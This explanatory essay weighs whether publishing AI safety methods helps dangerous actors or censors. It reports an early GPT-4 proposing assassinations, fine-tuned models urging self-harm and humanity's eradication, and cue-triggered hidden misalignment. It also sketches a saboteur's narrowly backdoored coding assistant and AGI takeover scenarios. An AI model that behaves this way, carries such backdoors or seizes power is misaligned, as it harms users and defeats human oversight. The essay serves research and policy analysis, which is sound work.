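# Publication of AI safety techniques and its effect on access to powerful AI by dangerous actors

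## The question and the terms it uses

AI safety research produces methods for making AI systems do what they should and stopping them from doing harm. Researchers have mostly published these methods, as their field's norms encourage. Some writers object that publication helps people who should not have powerful AI, because the difficulty of making such systems obedient and reliable now holds those people back. Others answer that secrecy would leave AI systems less safe and harder to check.

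In 2022 the AI company Anthropic had to decide whether to publish a new training method. Its researchers had found a way to make a language model (a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own) follow its developer's intentions more precisely and with far less human labour. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) set out the method step by step, and the researchers also released the prompts, rules and sample answers. Near the end of the paper they wrote that such methods "lower the barrier to training AI models that behave in ways their creators intend", and so make it easier to train "pernicious systems" as well. But one of their reasons for the work was transparency. The older method relies on tens of thousands of human judgements, which often stay private and which nobody could summarise even if they were public, whereas a short list of rules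 shows anyone what the developer was aiming for.

### Safety techniques

A safety technique is any method meant to make an AI system do what it should or to stop it doing harm. Developers apply different techniques at different points in a system's life. In data filtering, the developer removes unwanted material from text before the model learns from it. Preference training happens after the model has learned to produce text. People compare pairs of the model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which answer they would prefer. The developer then trains the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly.

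Training on written principles, the method in the Anthropic paper, replaces some of those human judgements with rules. It has two stages. In the first, a model that already follows instructions answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a rule, and rewrites it, often several times. The researchers then train the model on the final versions. In the second stage, a model picks which of two answers fits the rules better, and its choices replace human ones in preference training. Anthropic still used human judgements of helpfulness. Hired raters judged the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human judgements of harm.

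Output classifiers are separate models that run while people are using the system, screening the main model's output and blocking what the developer has forbidden. The last two kinds of technique, interpretability and evaluation, help people understand a system without changing its behaviour. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings, with the aim of recovering the procedures it has learned. Evaluation means testing a system for dangerous abilities, or for a tendency to use them.

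### Alignment, and with whom

Much safety research is called alignment research, and "alignment" can mean two things. An intent-aligned system tries to do whatever its operator wants. A value-aligned system acts on good values of its own, so it may refuse its operator. For example, an intent-aligned system would draw up a list of likely dissidents if a secret police force asked for one, while a value-aligned system would decline.

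Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, similarly divide researchers' definitions of alignment into "minimal" and "maximal" ones. The minimal group includes one by the researcher Paul Christiano, who calls a system aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, even when it is mistaken about what that is. The maximal definitions require morally good results. They also found a third group, which defines alignment as just the absence of certain dangerous failures. People who disagree about whether alignment research is safe to publish may therefore mean different things by "alignment".

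The alignment target is the person or group whose goals a system is built to serve. It can be the developer, the user, or in principle everyone. Commercial chatbots mostly serve the developer, who wants them to help users but also to refuse some requests. OpenAI trained an early version of its language model GPT-4 only to help the user. Guest and colleagues recount that when a tester posed as an anti-AI radical, this version suggested assassinating leaders of the field, naming them and giving reasons. OpenAI trained the model further to make it less harmful before releasing it. If the user was the target, the early version was arguably better aligned than the released one.

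Alignment also comes in degrees, and it can lapse. *Misalignment or misuse* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) distinguishes a system whose goals currently match its target's from one whose goals adjust as the target's change. Carrying out a plan with many steps requires the second kind, but a single misuse of a very powerful system might do terrible damage even if the goals matched only at the time.

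### Malicious and reckless actors

A malicious actor wants to use AI to do serious harm or to dominate others, as with a terrorist group that wants help with a biological weapon. A reckless actor intends no harm but accepts risks to others that it would not accept for itself. A company that releases a system too early may be reckless, because it can collect much of the profit while the rest of the world suffers most of the harm from any catastrophe. A safety technique is useful to the terrorists because they want a system that carries out their instructions, and to the company because it wants a system that is unlikely to go badly wrong. The company may respond to a safer system by taking more risk with it (risk compensation).

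Malicious use is not always easy to identify. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the use of alignment methods for censorship, note that societies disagree about where free speech ends and hate speech begins. They use the word misuse only for clearer cases, in which controlling a model's output violates internationally recognised human rights or serves a few powerful actors to the detriment of the model's users. They name governments and large AI companies as possible malicious actors, so a dangerous actor may already have its own model.

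### What a laboratory can publish

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) surveyed the threats from deliberate misuse in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* and observed that AI papers share anything from a rough outline to the full source code. The difference matters because each kind of release saves the reader a different amount of work.

- **An idea.** A model can criticise its own answers against written rules and learn from the corrections. One sentence conveys this, and a skilled team might be able to work out the rest.
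- **A paper.** This adds the procedure, the results and the mistakes. Bai and colleagues reported, for example, that too much training made their model preachy, so that it told people they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile questions. They also listed the adjustments that had helped. The next team does not have to discover these things for itself.
- **Code.** Some methods are hard to program well. Bai and colleagues thought that the first stage of their own method might be especially accessible because it does not need an efficient implementation of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that the second stage depends on.
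- **Training data.** These are the example requests, the answers and the judgements about them, which can be slow and expensive to collect.
- **Model weights.** These are the numbers that training produces, and they amount to the finished model.

Releasing a model's weights, known as open weights, lets anyone with enough hardware run the model and change it, including cheaply removing most of its safeguards. A developer can instead keep the weights and let people use the model through a website, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Published techniques often come up in the same discussions as open weights, but a technique provides a way to shape a system rather than a working system, so it is worth little to someone who has no system to apply it to. Anthropic published the idea, the paper and some of the data in 2022, but kept the trained models.

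### The barrier argument

A barrier is anything that now keeps an actor from building or using powerful AI, such as cost, lack of know-how, unreliable systems or fear of an accident. The barrier argument is that published safety techniques remove a barrier that now restrains dangerous actors. *The alignment trap*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, comes close to stating it in full. It starts from the observation that many people in AI already see reasons to keep research on more capable systems private, and proposes that they consider the same for safety research. The argument needs four premises:

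1. Some dangerous actors hold back or fall short because they cannot make powerful AI reliable enough for their purposes.
2. Published safety techniques would supply what they lack.
3. They would not soon get it otherwise.
4. The harm this causes exceeds the harm that publication prevents.

The first premise covers actors that fall short and actors that hold back. An actor falls short when it tries to use AI to do harm but the system does not do what the actor wants. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that without any alignment, catastrophic misuse "seems extremely hard, perhaps in many cases practically impossible", since alignment is what makes an AI system's behaviour predictable and useful. They conclude that work to stop AI from escaping human control may add to the risk of humans misusing it. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, another forum essay, says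 more bluntly that a very clever AI that does not do what you want is useless. An actor holds back when it could use the system but is afraid to. Guest and colleagues expect a danger of catastrophic accidents to deter anyone considering deploying a system, including malicious actors.

The second premise holds only if a technique works for purposes its inventors would reject. Ball and Hackemann call alignment methods "purpose-agnostic tools". The same training method that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can stop it from discussing a historical event. The published material must also supply what the dangerous actor lacks. A group that already understands a method but has no model to apply it to gains nothing from another paper on it.

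The third premise concerns the counterfactual effect of publication, meaning the difference it makes to what actors would have known anyway. Without publication, they might still work the method out for themselves or steal it. Brundage and colleagues expected well-resourced actors to obtain secret code through espionage if they wanted it enough, but thought less capable actors might be easier to restrain. The word "soon" matters because there can be a case for secrecy even if it only delays these actors, provided that the delay is useful.

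Someone can accept all of this and still publish, so the argument needs the fourth premise, which requires comparing different kinds of harm. One commenter on *The alignment trap* leaned towards thinking that humans using AI to gain power is "probably less bad" than AI gaining power for its own purposes, depending on the humans and the AI. The commenter also doubted that unsolved problems in making AI obedient do much to stop people from building more powerful systems, and thought decisions about publication probably had to be made case by case.

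A related complaint is that safety research causes capability spillover, meaning that it also increases what AI systems can do. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much well-meant alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. If he is right, this work could do harm even if dangerous actors had never lacked a safety technique, because it would give everyone more powerful systems sooner. Conversely, the barrier argument could be sound even for a technique that adds nothing to what a model can do.

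### The fifth claim

Some writers add that the same barrier limits concentration of power, in which one person or a small group can impose its will without effective checks. *The alignment trap* argues from history that dictators have always had to work through other people, who are unreliable. Stalin could never be certain that his subordinates were loyal. The East German secret police depended on informants who made mistakes or changed sides, and Soviet planners could not process information fast enough to run an economy. The paper reasons that AI systems that obeyed their operator completely would free a ruler from all of these limits, so the limits will remain as long as AI is unreliable.

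This claim is separate from the four premises because it applies to people who already have the best AI systems and who may mean no harm at present. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suppose that a few people control an AI system powerful enough to dominate humanity, and they doubt that any human could be trusted with it. A person could worry about a dictator without believing that terrorists will ever benefit from a safety paper, or the reverse.

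### The case for publishing

Supporters of openness argue that shared methods make everyone's systems safer, including those of developers who would never have paid for the research themselves. Publication also lets outsiders repeat the experiments, find the conditions in which a method fails and improve it before anyone relies on it for something important. Guest and colleagues want decision-makers to consider sharing some findings only with people working on safeguards, but they accept that this would hamper scrutiny and say that it will often be the wrong choice. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* describes a bolder position, that researchers should be actively open even with work that could help bad actors, so that more people know about the risks and those building defences have something to build on. A commenter on *The alignment trap* disputed the idea that unreliable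 AI keeps anyone safe. The commenter also feared a permanent dictatorship but doubted that hiding alignment techniques would help, because the likely alternative to AI that humans can control is AI that nobody controls, which the commenter believed would wipe out humanity.

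## Whether malicious actors need alignment to misuse powerful AI

The first premise of the barrier argument applies to malicious actors only if they need alignment to do what they want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat this as half of a dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean future AI that can do every kind of intellectual work much better than humans. An AGI with goals its designers did not intend may take control of the world for itself. If it has the intended goals, the designers or somebody else may use it to dominate or kill people.

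Power and resources help with almost any goal, so an AGI able to overpower humanity would have a reason to do so. For example, a system that cared only about proving theorems could prove more of them if it had all the world's computers and nobody could switch it off. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung regard this argument for expecting a takeover as credible but not established. They also allow that some systems might be less dangerous, such as those with limited goals or those that act on habits learned in training and make no long plans.

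Simon Friederich argued in a 2023 paper that a completely aligned AGI could be misused because, by definition, it tries to do whatever its operators want. AGI would be so capable that a group with the only one, or nearly the only one, might hold far more power than any existing technology can give. If that group had terrible aims, it could achieve them.

This argument depends largely on the definition of alignment. Friederich means intent alignment, and someone who means value alignment can accept every step and still reply that a value-aligned system would refuse malicious operators. The argument also doesn't specify how a system comes to obey, so it cannot show that any current technique would help a malicious actor.

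### The people outside the target

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung restate the argument in terms of the alignment target. If the target is a company's board, the system gives weight only to what the directors want, so there is no limit to how badly outsiders may fare when their wants conflict with the directors'. Many technologies serve their owners at other people's expense, but AGI might be powerful enough for its owners to subdue everyone else.

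One objection is that A could contain every being whose interests matter morally, leaving nobody outside. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that this defeats the purely conceptual argument. But A would then contain both a would-be murderer and his victims, and the system could not give all of them what they want. It would have to refuse the murderer, which makes it much closer to a value-aligned system than to the obedient one Friederich had in mind.

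One practical reply to the objection is that anyone with enough access to a system can use alignment techniques to give it a new target, so a person it was aligned with at release could be excluded a week later. Ordinary users can mostly just try to talk a system into misbehaving, but its designers, or anyone who has stolen its weights, can retrain it. Even decent designers may work for a government that gives them no choice.

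### One murderer and three systems

Suppose a man wants to kill as many people as he can, and he has a very capable AI system that could plan the attack and order the materials. The outcome then depends on how the system behaves.

- **The unruly system** ignores instructions. He asks for a plan and gets something else, or the system starts on some project of its own. He cannot use it for his attack, though it may be a danger to him and to everyone else.
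- **The obedient system** does what anyone tells it. He gets his plan, and help with each step.
- **The refusing system** has values of its own, and they rule out mass murder. It understands the request perfectly well and declines.

Alignment research can make misuse easier or harder. Publishing a way to make unruly AI systems obedient helps malicious actors misuse them, while publishing a way to make obedient systems refuse harmful requests may hinder that misuse.

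Training an AI system to refuse harmful requests stops a malicious actor only if someone else decides how the system is trained. A company that sells him access can make its system refuse. If he trains his own, he will train it to obey and skip the training that makes it refuse. Refusal therefore protects people much less against someone who owns the system and knows how to change it than against a customer.

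Developers often use the same technique, preference training, to make models helpful and honest and to make them harmless. The outcome depends on which answers they reward. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that training for helpfulness and honesty makes a model more likely to hand over dangerous information. Training for harmlessness counters this, but they argue that a model that lacked helpfulness and honesty would be much less dangerous to begin with.

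They expect that an AGI with a firm goal of resisting misuse would mostly succeed, since it would be smarter than the people trying to misuse it. They worry that developers will only partly succeed, building a system obedient enough to carry out a plan but not stubborn enough to refuse a bad one. Customers do not want an assistant that argues with them. Some safety researchers also aim for corrigibility, which means that people can correct a system after building it, but this also allows people to redirect it.

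### How much obedience misuse requires

The system in the example is perfectly obedient, but no real system needs to be. How closely a system must follow its user depends on what the user is trying to do. Static alignment means that the system's goals match the user's but may stop matching when the user's goals change. Under dynamic alignment the match lasts, either because the system's basic goal is to do whatever the user wants at the time or because something reliably updates its goals.

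Suppose the man chooses a target on Monday and learns on Thursday that the police are watching it. A statically aligned system might carry on with Monday's plan, while a dynamically aligned one would switch to his new plan, so it could serve him through a campaign lasting months. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that static alignment makes catastrophic misuse less likely, though it can also turn quickly into misalignment. They leave open which kind current techniques produce. Training a model to follow instructions seems to produce dynamic alignment, because the model's behaviour changes with the instruction, whereas training it on a fixed set of human preferences seems to produce static alignment.

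A single catastrophic act may need very little alignment, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see a possible worst case in which partial alignment hardly reduces the chance of an AI takeover but still makes one terrible misuse possible. They also see a possible good case in which a system is aligned enough not to seize power but not enough to be much use to a tyrant.

An unreliable AI system is more likely to fail at longer plans. If each step goes as intended 99% of the time, and nobody notices or corrects mistakes, a ten-step plan succeeds about 90% of the time and a hundred-step plan about 37%. Unreliability is therefore a serious obstacle to a long operation that the system runs alone, but a minor one for a person who asks a few questions and checks the answers.

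Another objection is that present systems may already obey well enough. Commercial chatbots follow most instructions, and when Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung were writing in 2025, no company had managed to prevent misuse of its models, including by state actors. For these users, the remaining barrier inside the model is refusal, so a new technique for making models obey would add little.

The evidence they report on biological weapons supports the same conclusion, though newer models have surpassed the ones it covers. In two 2024 tests, one by Mouton and colleagues and one by Patwardhan and colleagues, some groups planned a biological attack with only the internet and others also had a language model. Neither test found a significant difference in how workable the plans were. Reports by Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 gave more signs that models were becoming useful for such work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum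 and Dung thought that most people who might want this help would still lack laboratory skills and equipment, and a more obedient chatbot would not provide the equipment.

The premise that malicious actors need alignment to misuse powerful AI looks weak for those who want information from a chatbot, but considerably stronger for those who want an AI system to run a long operation unsupervised.

### When unreliability protects anyone

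Unreliability can hinder a malicious actor without making other people safer. The actor might realise that he cannot control the system and leave it switched off, or he might switch it on and get nonsense. Unreliability protects people in both of these cases. But the system might also do something destructive that he never asked for. People would then face an accident instead of misuse, and if the system is an AGI, that accident could be the takeover on the other side of the dilemma.

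Whether the danger of accidents deters a malicious actor depends on what he wants. Guest and colleagues expected it to deter malicious actors along with everyone else. That is plausible for someone who hopes to rule a country afterwards, because he needs the country to survive, but less plausible for someone who wants to kill as many people as possible, because an uncontrolled system that kills them would still serve his aim.

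An AI system's disobedience offers the least protection when the system is very powerful, which is also when misuse would be worst. A weak model that misunderstands its instructions wastes its user's time, but a very powerful one may not fail so harmlessly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung compare misaligned AGI to superintelligent aliens on their way to Earth with unknown intentions. Few people would be reassured to hear that the aliens had ignored a murderer's orders.

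### Training a model to do harm

Much of this concerns systems that nobody has built, but researchers have tested what happens when an existing model is trained to behave badly in one particular way. The model often starts to behave badly in many other ways, an effect called emergent misalignment. If a malicious actor customised a model and it then misbehaved at random, that would be the kind of barrier the first premise describes.

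Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. Their experiment used 6,000 requests for Python code, according to Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Each request was paired with an answer containing a security flaw the user had not asked for. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's model GPT-4o on these examples, and it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves and argued for the eradication of humanity, according to Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*.

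Wang and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment and got the same effect from wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. They asked each model 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. When they asked a model trained only on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

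Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including villains, from the text it first trains on. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens its imitation of villains, because villains are more likely to give such answers, and the model then shows villains' other habits too. They found an internal feature of GPT-4o that was active on the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and they could also bring misaligned models back almost to normal.

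The size of the effect varies a great deal. In one test in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Domingues and colleagues made a broader comparison, with eight open-weight models and thirteen sets of training data. They scored eight kinds of bad behaviour and left out test questions on the subject of the training. Each score is the increase in bad answers as a share of the largest increase possible:

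shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A model that went from 20% bad answers to 60% would score 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen's score may be so low because the training method reached too little of its unusual architecture. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, so another run might give somewhat different figures.

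### Whether this stops a malicious customiser

Some of these results would trouble a malicious customiser, because an assistant that lies to its user and gives incoherent answers is less useful for planning a complicated crime. Deceptive answers became more common in every model that Domingues and colleagues tested, though they were common before the training too. All eight models also became less coherent, and in the worst case the share of coherent answers fell by about 27 percentage points.

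Adjusting the training is also not an easy way to get the narrow behaviour without the broad one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found no strong case of a model that learned its narrow task about as well as the others but behaved clearly better elsewhere.

But most malicious actors have no need to train a model on bad answers. The man in the example wants accurate, useful answers to harmful questions. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every query, with no training to refuse harmful ones. It showed some harmful behavior, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and scored 7% on their measure of misalignment, but it was not broadly misaligned. A model can therefore be very compliant without being broadly misaligned, and the second premise of the barrier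 argument is that safety techniques supply compliance.

Emergent misalignment also shows up mainly as harmful answers to innocent questions. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave their models a standard set of harmful requests and found that the answers had hardly changed. Domingues and colleagues found the smallest shifts on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with no model above 0.176. Emergent misalignment does little to help someone who wants a weapon, and there is little sign that it would hinder them if they already had a compliant model.

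Emergent misalignment is a more serious obstacle for a saboteur. Suppose someone wants to distribute a programming assistant that seems normal but quietly writes insecure code. If the assistant also praises mass murder when a user says he is bored, somebody will notice. The saboteur needs the bad behaviour to stay narrow, so a published remedy for emergent misalignment might help.

### Whether the remedies remove the obstacle

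One remedy is to train the model again on good examples. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned, but the model trained on it was more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. This difference is important for a saboteur, because the health advice made the model seem decent while leaving more of the original fault in place.

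Rao and colleagues cast doubt on how easy such repairs are. In their experiments, 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to repair a model trained on risky advice. But the good answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared.

A more selective remedy is inoculation prompting. The developer adds a short instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, and leaves it out when people use the model. Training then puts less pressure on the model's general character to change, because the instruction already accounts for the bad answers. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the instruction mentioned Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but kept writing in English. They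 then tried the method on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including the insecure code. The broad misalignment almost vanished, but the models still showed the narrow behaviour they were trained on.

This comes close to what the saboteur needs, and it is a published safety technique. However, the narrow bad behaviour does not always survive. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a related method that inoculates a model at an earlier stage of training. In one version, the narrow behaviour fell from 49% of answers to 21%, and the broad kind from 41% to 17%. Ordinary inoculation prompting reduced the narrow behaviour even further in the same experiments, so it would not have helped a customiser who wanted to keep that behaviour. Tan and colleagues suggest that the narrow behaviour survived in their experiments because their instruction described general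 malice and did not mention the specific fault, so the result may depend on details such as the instruction's wording.

The remedies can also leave behind misalignment that appears only in response to certain cues. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when told to format its answers as a piece of Python, a model trained on a mixture with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Models that had first learned to write insecure code could still misbehave in response to such cues after training on 10,000 good examples.

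Inoculation prompting had a similar flaw. Instructions that looked like the training instruction could bring the misalignment back, even if they meant the opposite. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation: the instructions that revive the misalignment most strongly put the model in an internal state close to the one the training instruction produced.

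This is a nuisance for someone who wants to use a customised model in a long operation, because he cannot easily tell which harmless-looking phrase will set it off. It may not bother the saboteur, because his assistant passes the standard tests and its remaining misbehaviour appears mostly in contexts that resemble its training, which in his case means programming.

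## What each published technique gives to a developer with harmful aims

A saboteur who customises somebody else's model can change only part of it, but a developer that trains its own model controls every stage of the work, and so does a government that can give that developer orders. The benefit that such a developer or government would get from a published safety technique depends on the technique and on their aims.

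Some developers with harmful aims want an obedient model that will help with an attack or a purge. Censors want a model that refuses requests on subjects they choose. Most of the documented cases involve censors. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) argues that every improvement in alignment methods also makes it easier to suppress information and to slant answers without the user's knowledge.

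### Filtering the training data

A language model first learns by predicting text from a very large collection, much of it from the web. Before training, the developer removes duplicates, personal information and unwanted pages. Simple filters use lists, for example to block certain websites or count the obscene words on a page. More elaborate filters use a classifier, which is a model trained on labelled examples to recognise a kind of text. A classifier can detect a viewpoint even when a page contains none of the listed words.

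A program that filters obscene pages out of training data uses a list of words. If a censor replaces those words with the names of dissidents, the program removes pages about dissidents. A model that was never trained on text about an event cannot describe it unless later training or the user supplies the facts.

But the censor then has to train a model from scratch. Ball and Hackemann think only well-resourced actors with access to the whole training process can do this. An organisation that can afford to train a large model can also write its own list of words, so a paper on keyword filtering gives it very little. A paper on classifiers that detect abstract ideas might give it more. Someone who wants an obedient model gains nothing from either paper, since removing text does not teach a model to follow orders.

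### Preference training

Preference training teaches a model to give the kinds of answers that human raters prefer, so a developer shapes the model by choosing the raters and writing their instructions. A censor can pick sympathetic raters and brief them carefully. The method suits both kinds of harmful developer, because rewarding helpful answers makes a model obedient and rewarding refusals on chosen subjects makes it censor them.

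Anyone reusing the technique needs the model's weights or a paid service that lets customers train a company's model further. They also need many comparisons between model responses. Bai and colleagues trained on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness alone.

Later research has made the procedure easier. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe direct preference optimisation, which trains the model straight from the comparisons, without a second model to predict people's choices. This example fits the second premise of the barrier argument. The published improvement saves work for anyone training a model, whatever their purpose, although they still have to obtain the comparisons.

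### Written principles

Training on written principles saves some of that labour. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles, by their own account in a fairly ad hoc way. In the first stage, a model criticised and revised an answer to each of 182,831 requests four times, each time using a principle picked at random. In the second stage, a model chose between two answers according to a principle, such as an instruction to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. A developer could substitute "a loyal party member" and run the rest of the procedure unchanged.

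The researchers expected this kind of reuse, at least in its innocent forms. They thought the method could change a model's tone, personality, or answers to particular categories of question. Their warning that such methods "lower the barrier" covered the whole move from instructions to preference training and then to written principles. They also worried that, with less need for human feedback, a company might release a model that people had hardly tested or observed. This second worry applies more to reckless developers.

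The method helps a censor more than it helps a developer that wants an obedient model. It automates teaching a model what not to say, but it starts from a model that already follows instructions, so a developer that wants an obedient model must already have one. The researchers expected that later work could do without human judgements of helpfulness too.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment (2024) also relies on written rules. The developer teaches the model the rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers, without needing people to write examples of the reasoning or judge pairs of answers. Ball and Hackemann consider such methods especially flexible because a developer can edit the rules instead of collecting new judgements. Publishing the rules would let outsiders compare them with the model's behaviour, but a developer with something to hide would keep them private.

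### Output classifiers and hidden instructions

A developer trains an output classifier on examples of text labelled as permitted or forbidden, so the developer's labels determine what it blocks. The classifier often screens users' questions as well as the model's answers.

Financial Times reporters seem to have seen one of these filters operate. The Chinese model Yi-large gave them an answer critical of President Xi Jinping, then replaced it with a refusal. Ball and Hackemann presume that a filter outside the model caught the answer, using either keywords or a classifier.

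Classifier filters cost little to run, and a developer can change them without retraining the main model. They don't remove any information from that model. A more accurate classifier blocks fewer answers by mistake, which is as useful to a censor as to a company that wants to block bomb-making instructions while still answering chemistry students' questions. It doesn't help a developer make its own model more obedient.

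The system prompt is even easier to use, because changing it takes no more skill than writing a sentence. It consists of hidden instructions that the developer places before each conversation, covering what role the model should play and what it should avoid.

### Representation engineering

A running model holds information in large arrays of numbers called activations. A researcher using representation engineering first trains a small classifier to recognise a trait, such as honesty, in these numbers. The researcher then inserts the matching pattern into the model as it runs to strengthen or weaken the trait. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung list helpfulness, fairness, anger and the tendency to seek power among the traits that people can adjust this way.

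A developer can use the method to make a model more dishonest as well as more honest. Similarly, Wang and colleagues strengthened a feature associated with villains in an ordinary model, and the model began to misbehave. The method requires access to the model's activations, which for a closed model means working for the company or stealing the weights. With open weights, anyone with the hardware and the skill can try it.

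The first half of the method might also help people check a developer. An auditor could use the classifier to see what a model represents internally while it answers, without changing the model. But the developer of a closed model decides whether to give the auditor the necessary access.

### Evaluation and auditing

An evaluator writes questions, decides what counts as a good answer, puts the questions to the model and scores the results. Outsiders can do this through an ordinary account, so evaluation helps them more than any other technique. Ball and Hackemann want standard tests for suppressed information and political slant that work even when the developer refuses to cooperate. They find existing tests too narrow. Some cover only Chinese censorship or information about historical figures, and many tests of political bias use a left–right scale that reveals little about authoritarian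 leanings.

A censor could also use a public list of questions that reveal suppression to find subjects its model still discusses despite the censorship. Publishing the list probably helps outsiders more than the censor, because the censor already knows what it is trying to hide and can write its own questions.

Research on robustness, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when people try to trick it, is harder to classify. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that it may be an exception to their argument, because it doesn't give a model new goals and could stop users from talking a model into misbehaving. They assume a decent developer and a malicious user. If the developer is a censor and the user wants to read about a massacre, robustness helps the censor. Ball and Hackemann describe a libertarian view that ways around a model's refusals are a kind of "freedom insurance", like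 the VPNs people use to get past internet censorship.

Ball and Hackemann rated how much computing power and skill the first four techniques in this table require. The entries for the last two are rougher estimates.

| Technique | What a new user of it would replace | Access | Computing power | Skill | Whom it chiefly serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | The list or labels of unwanted text | The whole training process | Very high | High | The developer |
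| Preference training | The raters and their instructions | Weights, or a service for further training | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | The developer |
| Written principles | The principles | Weights, or a service for further training | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | The developer, and outsiders if the principles are public |
| Output classifiers | The labelled examples | The running service | Negligible to moderate | Low to moderate | The developer |
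| Representation engineering | The trait to strengthen or weaken | Activations | Modest, with no full retraining | High | The developer, and auditors it admits |
| Evaluation | The questions and the marking scheme | An ordinary account | Low | Low to moderate | Outsiders, and the developer |

### China's rules for chatbots

Chinese companies use several of these techniques together because the state requires it. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, must approve most chatbots before the public can use them. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that a company had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether its model gave safe answers. It also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline. About half of those concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party, according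 to the passage quoted in Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024).

According to a longer extract in *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024), on the linguistics blog Language Log, a service must also cut off anyone who asks three improper questions in a row or five in a day. A commenter there copied out some test questions that the Financial Times had published, including one that asks for five attention-grabbing Twitter topics about cooperation between the United States and Taiwan.

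The official figures are much lower. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025, calls for at least 2,000 test questions and at least 500 that the model should refuse. Both accounts may be right, since the standard came out later and sets only minimums, and the regulator may expect more.

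The standard deals with each stage of a model's development in turn:

- **Collecting data.** The company samples each source and rejects it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It then filters everything it keeps, using methods such as keywords, classifiers and checks by hand. The keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries, and the company must update it every week.
- **Training.** The company must treat safe output as one of its main measures of quality. One suggested way to achieve this is further training on examples that people have labelled for safety, with at least one reviewer approving each label.
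- **Testing.** At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks. This applies to what the model itself produces, before any outside filter has removed anything.
- **Running the service.** The company screens what users type and may suspend those who repeatedly enter forbidden material.

The list of 31 risks supports the view that the methods don't depend on the purpose. It includes subverting state power and harming the national image alongside terrorism, pornography, sex discrimination and breaches of privacy, and a company can use one classifier for all of them.

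The standard also calls for at least 500 questions that the model should *not* refuse, on subjects that include China's political system, history and heroes. The Chinese state evidently does not want a chatbot that refuses every sensitive question. Presumably it wants the approved answer, which is harder to produce than a refusal and gives a censor more reason to want good training methods.

It is uncertain how strictly anyone enforces these measures. The American research centre that translated the Standardization Administration of China's text doubts that the tougher ones are enforceable while Chinese companies compete so fiercely. Axios points out that chatbots are unpredictable, so the government can never be completely sure they will avoid sedition. It adds that political controls take time and computing power that companies could have used to improve their models. Unreliable AI is therefore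 a nuisance to censors, as the first premise of the barrier argument requires, and a technique that made models more reliable would reduce that nuisance.

Some censorship spreads without any safety technique, and developers don't need to intend it. Western models also withhold information when people question them in simplified Chinese. Ball and Hackemann attribute this to the text available for training, which the Chinese government has heavily influenced.

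### The changes to Grok

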